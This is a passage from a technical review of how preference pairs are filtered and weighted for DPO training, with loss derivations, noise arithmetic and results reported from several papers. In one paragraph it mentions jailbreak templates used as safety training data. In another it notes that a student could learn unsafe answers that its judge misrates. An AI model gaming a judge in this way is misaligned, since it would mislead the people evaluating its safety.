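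For the main test, the team selected the top 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma student. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the gains were 4.7 points for Llama and 7.1 for Gemma. Selecting pairs only by a large reward gap or only by a small implicit gap worked less well.

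Most of these runs used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. A later experiment started from 10,000 pairs and added another 10,000 from one of three sources. Two were filtered sets built on prompts the student had rewritten, and the third was more prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows the Llama student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Added pairs | SimPO | DPO |
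|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, no selection | 35.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten prompts, largest reward gaps | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Rewritten prompts, combined metric | 43.8% | 42.8% |

With DPO, selecting for the largest reward gaps did worse than no selection, and selecting by the combined metric only matched no selection. The prompts changed along with the selection rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap, but it suggests that a filter that works with one loss may not work with another.

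Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining difference takes less than half as many steps as random sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes that the reward scores are correct and that the method picks a new pair after every update. Neither assumption holds for a filter that runs once before training and uses an imperfect reward model.

### Wide gaps as a sign of a poor prompt

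Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, set an upper limit on the gap. They reason that a vague prompt makes the model's answers vary widely, and the worst of them is very bad. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), removes the whole prompt when the rejected answer is short, scores low, or scores far below the chosen one.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. ArmoRM, a public reward model, picked the best and worst answers to each prompt. The strongest setting put all three cutoffs at the median and kept 4,538 prompts.

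| Filter | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Rejected answer's length and score | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| The same, plus an upper limit on the gap | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The two rules on the rejected answer account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the gap limit removed another third of the pairs and raised each benchmark score by less than one point.

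Filtering by reward gap alone had some effect. Yu and colleagues trained one student on the half of the data with the smallest gaps and another on the half with the largest. On validation prompts, the small-gap student averaged 0.1854 under ArmoRM and the large-gap student 0.1799, compared with 0.1831 without filtering. Filtering by the rejected answer's score raised the average to 0.1880, about twice the gain from keeping the small-gap half. They used ArmoRM for both filtering and grading, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact size of the differences.

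This result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found that better rejected answers did not help when the chosen answer was already the best one. But Pan's team swapped the rejected answer and kept the prompt, while RIP drops the prompt. When Yu and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts and used a less extreme rejected answer, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed at 48.2%, although scores on the other two benchmarks rose by about three points. On AlpacaEval 2, at least, a poor rejected answer seems to matter mainly as a sign of a poor prompt.

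Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, needed the opposite kind of rule. They trained small models to transcribe scanned documents and used DPO mainly to stop a fault in which the model repeats the same text until it hits the length limit. For each of 23,726 documents they had four model transcriptions and a reference, which makes ten possible pairs. A large prompted judge graded every transcription from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria, and the average decided which pairs to keep:

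- If both answers scored below 800, they dropped the pair.
- If the better one scored from 800 to 899, they required a gap of at least 400.
- If it scored 900 or more, they required a gap of at least 200.

Better chosen answers need a smaller gap. These rules and further quality checks left 49,170 of 237,260 pairs. The team set no upper limit on the gap and kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers, because the student produced such loops and the training was meant to stop them. After DPO, the rate of looping fell from 1.61% to 0.20% in the best 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.01% to 0.40% in the best 7-billion-parameter one, with transcription quality almost unchanged. The results cover only one DPO version of each model, so they do not show how much the thresholds contributed.

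### Moving the threshold and losing the data

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum reward gap in Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice is DPO repeated in rounds. In each round, the student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote several answers to every prompt and GPT-4o wrote one more. GPT-4o then rated all the answers from 0 to 6, so the scorer was also a teacher and not external in the sense used here. The chosen answer had to be rated 5 or 6, and the rejected answer had to score lower by at least the minimum gap.

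| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The student scored 31.7% before training. A margin of 3 scored best, but the team ran each setting only once, and the scores across all settings differed by at most 2.4 points. Another run in the same study, with a margin of 2 but different training code, reached 43.9%, so implementation details may matter more than the margin. The sweep has no run without a margin filter, so it cannot show whether requiring a minimum margin helps, although Tsai and colleagues note that the method's original developers had found filtering beneficial.

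Raising the margin changed several things at once, so the results don't establish that 1,815 well-separated pairs are as useful as 148,764 ordinary ones. At the study's batch size of 32, one pass through the smallest set takes 57 updates, against about 4,650 for the largest. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer also rose from 30% to 35%. Cleaner labels may have made up for the lost data, or the student may have gained most of what it could from the first few thousand pairs. One could separate these explanations by drawing 1,815 pairs at random from each of the five sets and training on each sample for the same number of steps.

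The random 40% in Huang and colleagues' test serves this purpose. Yu and colleagues matched the set sizes the other way, by filtering a larger pool down to 20,000 pairs. The student trained on these pairs reached 58.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 48.4% with 20,000 unfiltered pairs. With only 4,538 filtered pairs it reached 57.8%, so in this case the choice of pairs mattered far more than their number.

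### Why a threshold does not carry over

RIP capped the reward gap at 0.042 when ArmoRM scored the answers and at 1 when a prompted judge scored them from 0 to 10. Neither limit applies to the other scorer, because the size of a gap depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, makes every gap ten times as wide without changing the rankings.

Even two models that both produce Bradley-Terry scores can differ in how widely their scores spread. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers normally distributed scores. If their standard deviation is 1, only about 12% of randomly drawn pairs have a gap above 2.2 in either direction, the point at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 90% confidence. If it is 5, about 76% do. A minimum gap of 2.2 would therefore be a severe filter with the narrower spread and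 a mild one with the wider one. A wider spread does not prove that a model judges better, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on training, not by its raw scores.

Developers can set the cutoff at a percentile, as Yu and colleagues did, or divide the gaps by the standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues did. Both methods make the cutoff independent of the reward model's scale, though a percentile cutoff discards the same share of a clean dataset as of a dirty one. To turn a gap into a probability that the label is right, developers need a sample of pairs with trusted labels. Plotting each dataset's gaps first, as Djuhera and colleagues did, shows how many pairs a cutoff would remove.

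### Which disagreements are real

Part of the dispute over whether the gap should be large or small comes from not specifying which gap is meant. A preference pair can have both a large reward gap and a small implicit gap, and the combined metric gives such pairs high scores.

Part of the difference also comes from the data. In Anthropic-HH, people compared two given answers, and a small gap often means an unreliable label. In the WildChat experiment, ArmoRM chose the best and worst of 64 answers, so every gap was positive and even the smaller ones separated the extremes of a large sample. An upper limit on the gap there removes few pairs with unreliable labels and many bad prompts. HelpSteer2, a dataset with human scores for two answers per prompt, lies between these cases. Yu and colleagues got slightly better validation scores from its pairs with the smallest gaps, but their best filter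 for it used only the length of the rejected answer.

A threshold on the reward gap alone does not account for the student model, even though the same pair can be new to one student and redundant for another. Yu and colleagues reused their cutoffs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 82.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 70.5 when trained on unfiltered data. However, that student wrote the answers in its own training pairs, so the pairs were already suited to it.

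Recommendations for DPO still conflict. Lin and colleagues replace the reward gap with the implicit gap and again recommend large values, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends small ones. Label noise may explain the disagreement, since the pairs that are hard for a model to rank include both mislabeled pairs and correctly labeled ones that teach subtle distinctions. Testing both recommendations on the same pairs, with the same student and a known share of reversed labels, could show whether the benefit of the subtle pairs outweighs the harm from the mislabeled ones.

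## Keeping every pair but changing its weight

A filter discards a pair that scores just below its threshold but gives full weight to one just above it. A weighted loss, such as Gallego's refined DPO, keeps both pairs and uses the reward scores to set how strongly, and in which direction, each one moves the student.

### From two scores to a target probability

Let s_c and s_r be the reward scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Refined DPO turns them into a target probability τ, an estimate of how likely the chosen answer is to be the better one. Gallego proposes two rules:

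- The ratio rule sets τ = s_c / (s_c + s_r).
- The indicator rule sets τ = 1 if s_c is greater than s_r, and τ = 0 otherwise.

Another option is the Bradley-Terry formula, τ = σ(s_c − s_r). *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and multiplies the scores by a constant α to adjust their scale.

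Now let h be the student's implicit gap (β times the bracket in the DPO loss) and let p = σ(h) be the probability that the student itself gives to the chosen answer being better. Plain DPO minimises −log p. Swapping the label turns h into −h, and σ(−h) = 1 − p, so the DPO loss for the swapped pair is −log(1 − p). Refined DPO averages the two, with τ as the weight:

loss = −[ τ log p + (1 − τ) log(1 − p) ].

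With τ = 1 this is plain DPO, and with τ = 0 it is DPO on the swapped pair.

### Where the pull stops

The derivative of log p with respect to h is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. The derivative of the loss is therefore −τ(1 − p) + (1 − τ)p, which simplifies to p − τ. Since the reference model is frozen, h changes only through the student's two log-probabilities, and the gradient is

∇loss = β (p − τ) [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ].

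Gradient descent moves against this direction, so a step raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's when p is below τ and lowers it when p is above τ. When p equals τ, the pair contributes nothing to the student's gradient.

Gallego prints this formula with an extra minus sign and without β. The missing β affects only the step size, but the sign is wrong. With τ = 1, training with the printed gradient would lower the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Deng and colleagues print the correct sign. Gallego's loss is correct, and training software normally computes the gradient from the loss, so the error may not have affected the experiments.

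Plain DPO has no such stopping point. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) for a simplified case in which every answer has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. The loss then keeps falling as the implicit gap grows towards infinity, and β can slow this growth but not stop it. The loss can also approach its minimum while the chosen answers keep almost no probability, as long as the rejected ones lose theirs faster. Any τ strictly between 0 and 1 sets a finite target for the gap, but both answers can still become less likely together because the loss depends only on the gap.

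### Scores of 5 and 4

Suppose a judge gives the frank feedback 5 points and the flattering feedback 4. The ratio rule sets the target τ at 5/9, or 0.556, and the Bradley-Terry rule sets it at σ(1), or 0.731. The gradient reaches zero when h equals log(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 0.22 for the ratio rule and 1 for the Bradley-Terry rule. With β = 0.1, the bracket in the DPO loss must reach 2.2 under the ratio rule and 10 under the Bradley-Terry rule, so the Bradley-Terry rule moves the student more than four times as far on this pair.

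In the worked example at the start, the student had reached a bracket of 5, so p was 0.62. Plain DPO would push the student towards the frank answer with a weight of 0.38. The Bradley-Terry rule would push it in the same direction with a weight of 0.11. Under the ratio rule, the student has overshot, so the pair would push it back towards flattery with a weight of 0.07.

The rules differ even more on other scores:

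| Chosen score | Rejected score | Ratio rule | Bradley-Terry rule | Indicator rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.556 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.444 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.953 | 1 |

The ratio rule depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding a point to both 5 and 4 lowers the target to 0.545, and a negative score can produce a target of 2, which is not a valid probability. The Bradley-Terry rule depends on the size of the scale's unit. If a developer doubles every score, the target for the first row rises from 0.731 to 0.881. A judge that only answers safe (1) or unsafe (0) cannot produce a target above 0.731 unless the developer sets α above 1.

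Soft targets also raise the lowest loss a pair can reach. The loss on any pair starts at 0.693 and can fall only to 0.582 for a target of 0.731, or to 0.687 for a target of 0.556. A nearly flat loss curve may therefore just mean that most targets are close to one half.

### The indicator rule and ties

The indicator rule uses only hard targets. If the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, plain DPO trains on the pair unchanged, and if not, it trains on the pair with the label swapped. The rule therefore relabels the data, replacing the teacher's label with the reward model's ranking. Training also no longer has a stopping point, because p can approach 0 or 1 but never reach it.

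Both of Gallego's rules mishandle ties. The ratio rule divides zero by zero when both scores are zero. The indicator rule, read literally, sets τ to 0 for any tie, which reverses the pair without any basis in the scores. Ties are to be expected when the judge only labels answers safe or unsafe, for instance whenever a revision fails to make an unsafe answer safe.

According to the paper's appendix, all three experiments used the indicator rule, and Gallego discarded every tied pair. The experiments therefore tested an agreement filter with one addition. When the reward model ranked the rejected answer higher, refined DPO kept the pair and swapped the label, whereas the filter would have dropped the pair. The experiments did not test the ratio rule or the stopping point.

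### Three experiments with synthetic pairs

In all three experiments, Mixtral made the pairs by revising its own answers, as in the flattery example. The scorers and students differed.

| Task and student | Scorer of the training pairs | Test measure and its judge | Plain DPO | Refined DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, OpenHermes 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.98 |
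| Safety, Zephyr 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Role-play, SOLAR 10.7B | Mixtral | Neutral persona (0 to 5), Mixtral | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Role-play, SOLAR 10.7B | Mixtral | Neutral persona (0 to 5), GPT-4 | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| Sycophancy, SOLAR 10.7B | Not named | Objectivity, same scorer | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Sycophancy, SOLAR 10.7B | Not named | Quality of feedback (0 to 5), GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

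The safety data combined harmful requests with jailbreak templates, texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Gallego used 478 combinations for training and 52 for testing. Because the test set is so small, refined DPO's gain over plain DPO amounts to about two prompts for OpenHermes and about five for Zephyr. Refined DPO also scored higher than plain DPO on 61 harmless prompts (0.71 against 0.64 for OpenHermes and 0.85 against 0.84 for Zephyr), so the safety gain did not come from blanket refusals.

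Gallego attributes the safety result to the 18% of revisions that failed the safety check. Because the scores were only 0 or 1, none of these revisions could remain the chosen answer. The original replaced the revision as the chosen answer if it was safe, and the pair was dropped as a tie if both were unsafe. Pairs with two safe answers were also dropped, so every remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe answer.

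GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored the training pairs and judged the test answers. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 98% on a separate set of labelled answers. Even so, training on its scores could teach the student to give unsafe answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly rates as safe, and these would then raise the student's test results.

In the role-play experiment, a system prompt asks for a neutral, honest assistant, and the user then tells the model to be, for example, Bill Gates. Mixtral was the teacher, scorer and test judge, so Gallego had GPT-4 grade the same test answers as a check. GPT-4 also rated refined DPO higher, giving the top grade to 82.6% of its answers, compared with 76.5% for plain DPO. This supports the result, although GPT-4 may judge neutrality in some of the same ways as Mixtral.

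The sycophancy experiment used 200 prompts. The paper's appendix lists Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the study's scorers, depending on the task, but doesn't specify which was used here. The scorer was prompted to rate sentiment from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive), and the paper does not explain how this becomes an objectivity score where higher is better. The share of answers with the highest objectivity score rose from 17.1% before training to 74.2% with plain DPO and 83.1% with refined DPO. As the feedback became less flattering, GPT-4's rating of its quality fell slightly, from 4.60 to 4.10 with both methods. Consulting a second model, which graded only objectivity, did not prevent this drop.

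All three comparisons favour refined DPO, but none includes a run that drops the disputed pairs and trains with plain DPO on the rest. One baseline does filter, though it only trains the model to imitate the surviving answers, without using the rejected ones. The experiments support using a second model's judgments, but they don't show that keeping a disputed pair is better than removing it.

### Asking for a wider gap when the scores differ more

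Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the original label and use the scores to set how far apart the student should push the two answers. Their loss is

loss = −log σ( h − Δ ), with Δ = α log(s_c − s_r).

With α = 1, scores of 5 and 4 give an offset of log(5 − 4) = 0, so the loss for that pair is the same as in plain DPO. A reward gap of 4 gives an offset of 1.39, and a gap of 0.25 gives −1.39. Before training, the weight on a pair equals the gap divided by the gap plus one, so gaps of 4, 1 and 0.25 give weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

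Target probabilities can only weaken the push towards the chosen answer, while an offset can also strengthen it, so a large scoring error does more harm with an offset. The logarithm in the offset also requires a positive score gap, so a developer must first drop or swap every pair in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Amini and colleagues did not have this problem because they had used the scores to assign the labels.

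In a toxicity experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, plain DPO hardly reduced toxic output when trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO with an offset cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the gap between the two methods was much smaller. In a summarisation test with 100 prompts at each sampling temperature, GPT-4 chose the offset model's summaries in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the temperature.

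Newer tests found smaller gains. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) reran several such losses on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They took the strength of each preference from human ratings, so the results concern the losses rather than the quality of a reward model. On 800 test prompts, judged by a Skywork reward model, the offset method won 51.4% of comparisons with plain DPO at 1 billion parameters and 52.8% at 8 billion. Both confidence intervals included 50%. They also tested MMPO, a 2024 method that trains towards Bradley-Terry targets computed from quality margins, much like refined DPO with soft targets. MMPO won 49.1% of comparisons with plain DPO at the smaller size and 45.8% at the larger. They trained each model once and did not fully retune the older methods, but these results give no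 reason to expect much from soft targets alone.

Their own method did far better, with win rates of 61.5% and 65.3%. It subtracts a margin for the strength of the preference, corrects for answer length, and divides the result by a scale that a small network predicts from the prompt. With the same scale for all prompts, the larger model's win rate fell to 56.6%. More than half of its lead over plain DPO came from letting the scale vary by prompt, which suggests a single α for a whole dataset may be too crude. Learning the scale requires training five auxiliary models first.

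### Matching the reward gap directly

Fisch and colleagues drop the label altogether. They train the student so that its implicit gap equals the reward gap:

loss = ( s_c − s_r − h )².

This is reward model distillation. Its loss is minimized at the same point as that of refined DPO with the Bradley-Terry rule, because σ(h) equals σ(s_c − s_r) exactly when h equals s_c − s_r. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places both losses in one family, whose members differ in their target gap and in the distance measure they use. Plain DPO belongs to the same family, with an infinite target gap.

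The distance measure matters most for extreme scores. For a pair with a reward gap of 6 and a student whose implicit gap has reached 3, refined DPO gives a weight of only 0.04, because the gaps correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.95, which are almost the same. The squared loss gives the pair a weight of 6, three times what it gives a pair with a gap of 1 when the student is untrained. A few badly overrated answers can therefore dominate distillation, whereas the weight in refined DPO never exceeds 1.

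Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained both the reward model and the student on 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. A separate reward model labeled the pairs and graded the students. Distillation beat plain DPO when the longer summary was preferred in at most 50% of pairs or in more than 60%. At 50% or below, an ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best.

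On dialogue data without an added bias, distillation from one reward model and plain DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties. Distillation seems most useful when the preference data is skewed. The reward model in these tests was trained on the same pairs as the student, so it helped by smoothing the labels and not by adding outside information. An external model could add such information, but also its own errors.

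### Confidence from the student's own activations

Deng and colleagues test the Bradley-Terry rule in the two-sided loss, a combination missing from Gallego's experiments. Their scorer is not external, because it is a set of small classifiers that take the student's internal activations as input and separate safe from unsafe answers. It takes little enough compute that they can recompute the target probabilities and update the scorer at every training step.

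The full method produced toxic answers less often than plain DPO. Averaged over three safety benchmarks and two judges, the rate fell from 25.7% to 21.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, from 10.8% to 5.9% for a Qwen model of similar size, and only from 25.7% to 24.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

The full method also replaces the training pairs with pairs the scorer selects from the student's own answers. Plain DPO on the new pairs brought the smaller Llama model to 22.8%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from better pairs. The remaining 1.4 points came from the soft targets and the updates to the scorer. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.9% to 43.5%.

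### When to weight and when to remove

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) directly test whether weights should differ from pair to pair. They randomly reversed some of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their method estimates a reliability weight for each pair from the student's own margins, without an external reward model. The table gives win rates against a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the reversals did no net harm.

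| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| One soft target for all pairs | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the true noise rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Giving every pair the same soft target performed worse than plain DPO, even though the target matched the true noise rate. Both methods that treat pairs individually stayed above 50%, even when no labels were reversed (53.8% and 52.8%), so part of their advantage does not come from correcting errors.

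The case for weighting over removal is strongest when a developer cannot tell which labels are wrong. In this experiment, the weights flagged about 30% of the reversed pairs but also 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At most half of the flagged pairs were wrong, so deleting them all would have removed at least as many good labels as bad ones. Luo and colleagues also compared their weights with a method that discards suspicious pairs, in simulations where the errors were easy to spot. Of the pairs each method flagged, 95% were wrong for the discarding method and 91% for the weights, and the two recovered the true preference almost equally well. Removal is enough when the reward model can identify errors that clearly.

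A value of one half has a different effect in each loss. A reliability weight of one half has the same effect as removing the pair. A target probability of one half still trains the student to be indifferent between the two answers, and undoes any preference it has learned from other pairs. This is right when the answers are equally good but wrong when the reward model cannot judge them, as with proofs too difficult for it to evaluate, and both cases can produce nearly equal scores. If a developer knows that the reward model is weak on a type of prompt, removing those pairs is safer than setting their targets to one half.

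Removing a pair is also better than reweighting it when both answers are bad or the prompt is faulty. The target for such a pair can still be close to 1, so a weighted loss needs a separate filter to remove it. Training on a weak pair also takes as much computation as training on a strong one, which is a reason to remove weak pairs when data is plentiful.

The risk is greatest when the reward model is confidently wrong. If the teacher's label is correct but the reward model scores the rejected answer three points higher, the Bradley-Terry target is 0.05. An untrained student then gets a push of 0.45 in the wrong direction, nearly as strong as the 0.5 that plain DPO would have given it in the right direction. An agreement filter would only have dropped this one good pair. A developer who does not trust the reward model to reverse the teacher's labels can drop the pairs on which the two disagree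 and use soft targets for the rest.

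## What filtering does to label noise

An agreement filter removes correct labels along with wrong ones, in proportions that depend on how often each model errs. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of pairs and the reward model independently misranks 20%. Out of 100 pairs, both models are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4. The filter keeps these 68 pairs, of which 5.9% have the wrong label. Of the 32 pairs it drops, 16 have wrong labels and 16 have correct labels that the reward model disagreed with.

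The developer could instead replace the original label with the reward model's wherever they disagree. This keeps all 100 pairs, but it corrects 16 wrong labels and introduces 16 new errors, so the noise rate (the share of wrong labels) stays at 20%.

In general, if a is the teacher's error rate and b is the reward model's, then

share kept = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab,

noise rate after filtering = ab / [ (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab ].

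The second formula is easier to read as odds. If both models have an error rate of 20%, each has odds of 1 to 4 of being wrong, and filtering multiplies these to give odds of 1 to 16 that a kept label is wrong. Filtering therefore lowers the noise rate whenever the reward model is right more than half the time, even if it is less accurate than the teacher. Replacing the teacher's labels with the reward model's lowers the noise rate only if the reward model is more accurate.

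| Teacher's errors | Reward model's errors | Pairs kept | Noise after filtering | Correct labels among dropped pairs | Noise after adopting the reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 74% | 2.7% | 31% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 68% | 5.9% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 62% | 9.7% | 63% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% | 56% | 14.3% | 27% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 77% | 1.3% | 83% | 20% |

In the last row, the teacher's labels are already good, but the filter still discards almost a quarter of them, and five out of six of those were correct. Adopting the reward model's labels would make the dataset four times as noisy. All these figures are calculated as if the two models make errors independently. A pair that both models mislabel passes the filter.

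The same arithmetic also gives an estimate of the teacher's error rate from a disagreement rate, such as the 20–30% that Djuhera and colleagues found in open datasets. If the teacher and the reward model disagree on a share D of the pairs, and the reward model errs on a share b, the teacher's error rate is (D − b) / (1 − 2b). With D at 25%, the teacher's error rate is 19% if the reward model errs on 10% of pairs, but only 8% if it errs on 20%. A developer can therefore estimate the noise in the whole dataset by measuring b on a small sample with trusted labels.

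### Measured noise rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects noise rates from earlier papers. Crowd workers disagreed with the reference labels in 19–37% of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Language models disagreed with them in 15–34% of comparisons on MT-Bench, 22% on summaries of Reddit posts, and about 41% on a Meta dataset about helpfulness and safety. For trained reward models, the rates were 21–27% on the summaries and 35–37% on the Meta dataset.

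These ranges overlap, so a developer cannot assume that the scorer is more accurate than the labeller. That uncertainty favours filtering over relabelling. The rates also include noise in the reference labels. If a reward model errs on 10% of pairs and the reference labels independently err on 20%, the two disagree on 26%.

Newer estimates vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 39.0% of the items in Anthropic-HH, 47.8% in SHP and 3.6% in HelpSteer, all labelled by people, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, labelled by a language model. The items were single answers, so these are not rates of reversed pairs. Cleanlab compares each label with a model's prediction, so a labeller who makes the same mistake every time can look accurate.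 A low estimate for AI labels may therefore partly reflect their consistency.

### Three kinds of error

To measure the effect of noise, Gao and colleagues needed pairs whose true labels they knew. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its ranking as the truth. The student, a 770-million-parameter T5 model, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team grouped these at random into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of error:

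- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the true difference in score and a larger γ means more errors. It imitates people, who are less consistent on close comparisons.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each answer's score and prefers the answer with the higher total. It imitates a reward model that only approximates the true scores.

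Each kind of noise is tuned to the same overall error rates, but the errors fall on different pairs. For the Reddit summaries at an overall rate of 20%, γ is 0.9 for stochastic noise, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian error is 1.55. A close pair with a true gap of 0.5 has a 36% chance of a wrong label under stochastic noise and 41% under Gaussian noise. For a pair with a gap of 3, the chances are 3% and 9%. Under random noise, the chance is 20% for both pairs.

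After DPO, the team measured the student's win rate, which is how often the true reward model preferred its answers to those it gave before DPO. The kind of noise made no significant difference at a given rate, but the rate itself mattered a lot. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. DPO still improved the student at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

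Removing noise helps most when the data is very noisy, because the curve steepens as the noise rate rises. Cutting the rate from 45% to 35% should help far more than cutting it from 15% to 5%. Raising β, which regularises training by keeping the student closer to its starting state, generally failed to reduce the damage from noise. Increasing dropout, another form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the students worse.

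### A filter that missed the random flips

A filter based on confidence did help. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pair and kept only the pairs above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, students improved on both tasks at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though the filter removed more than half of the pairs. At 0.99, so little data remained that the students got worse. No threshold helped against random flips, and the remaining pairs had the same noise rate as before filtering.

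This failure is surprising, because the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the true labels. The paper gives the formula as

confidence = σ( s(x, y_c) − s(x, y_r) ),

where s is the true score. If y_c is the answer that the label marks as chosen, every wrong pair has a negative gap and a confidence below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then remove every wrong label, whatever had caused it, and leave a perfectly clean dataset. Yet the paper also states that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing.

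The results make sense if the filter used the size of the gap and ignored its sign, so that the confidence was σ(|gap|). This confidence is never below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 would drop close pairs, keeping only those with a gap of at least 1.39 in either direction. That would lower the noise rate for stochastic and Gaussian errors, which are concentrated in close pairs, but not for random flips, which are equally common among wide and narrow gaps.

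A filter can catch a random flip only by comparing the label with an independent judgment of which answer is better. An agreement filter makes this comparison, so it would have caught every flip with the true reward model. With a model that errs independently on 20% of pairs, it would have cut a noise rate of 20% to 5.9%. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of filters that use only the absolute gap, such as the one Lin and colleagues recommend. The gap filter was also tested under ideal conditions, because it used the true scores, which no developer has.

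### Removing doubtful pairs or swapping their labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested cleaning methods on the noise that real datasets already contain. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 methods, which differ in how they find doubtful pairs and in whether they remove these pairs or swap their labels:

- GPT-4o scores both answers, and a pair is doubtful if the rejected one scores higher (two methods, one removing and one swapping).
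- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is doubtful if more than half of them, or in a stricter version all of them, score the rejected answer higher (four methods).
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself score the pairs, and those with the lowest average reward gaps are doubtful (two methods).
- Five methods use no reward model. Two keep the 6,000 prompts with the most complex or most varied topics, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model to predict the answer.

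The student in the main test was Llama 3 8B, trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. Both stages used the cleaned data, so swapping a label also changed which answer the student imitated. A separate reward model scored the trained students. People labelled Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people and AI together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the average reward for the methods that use a judge or reward models.

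| Doubtful according to | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
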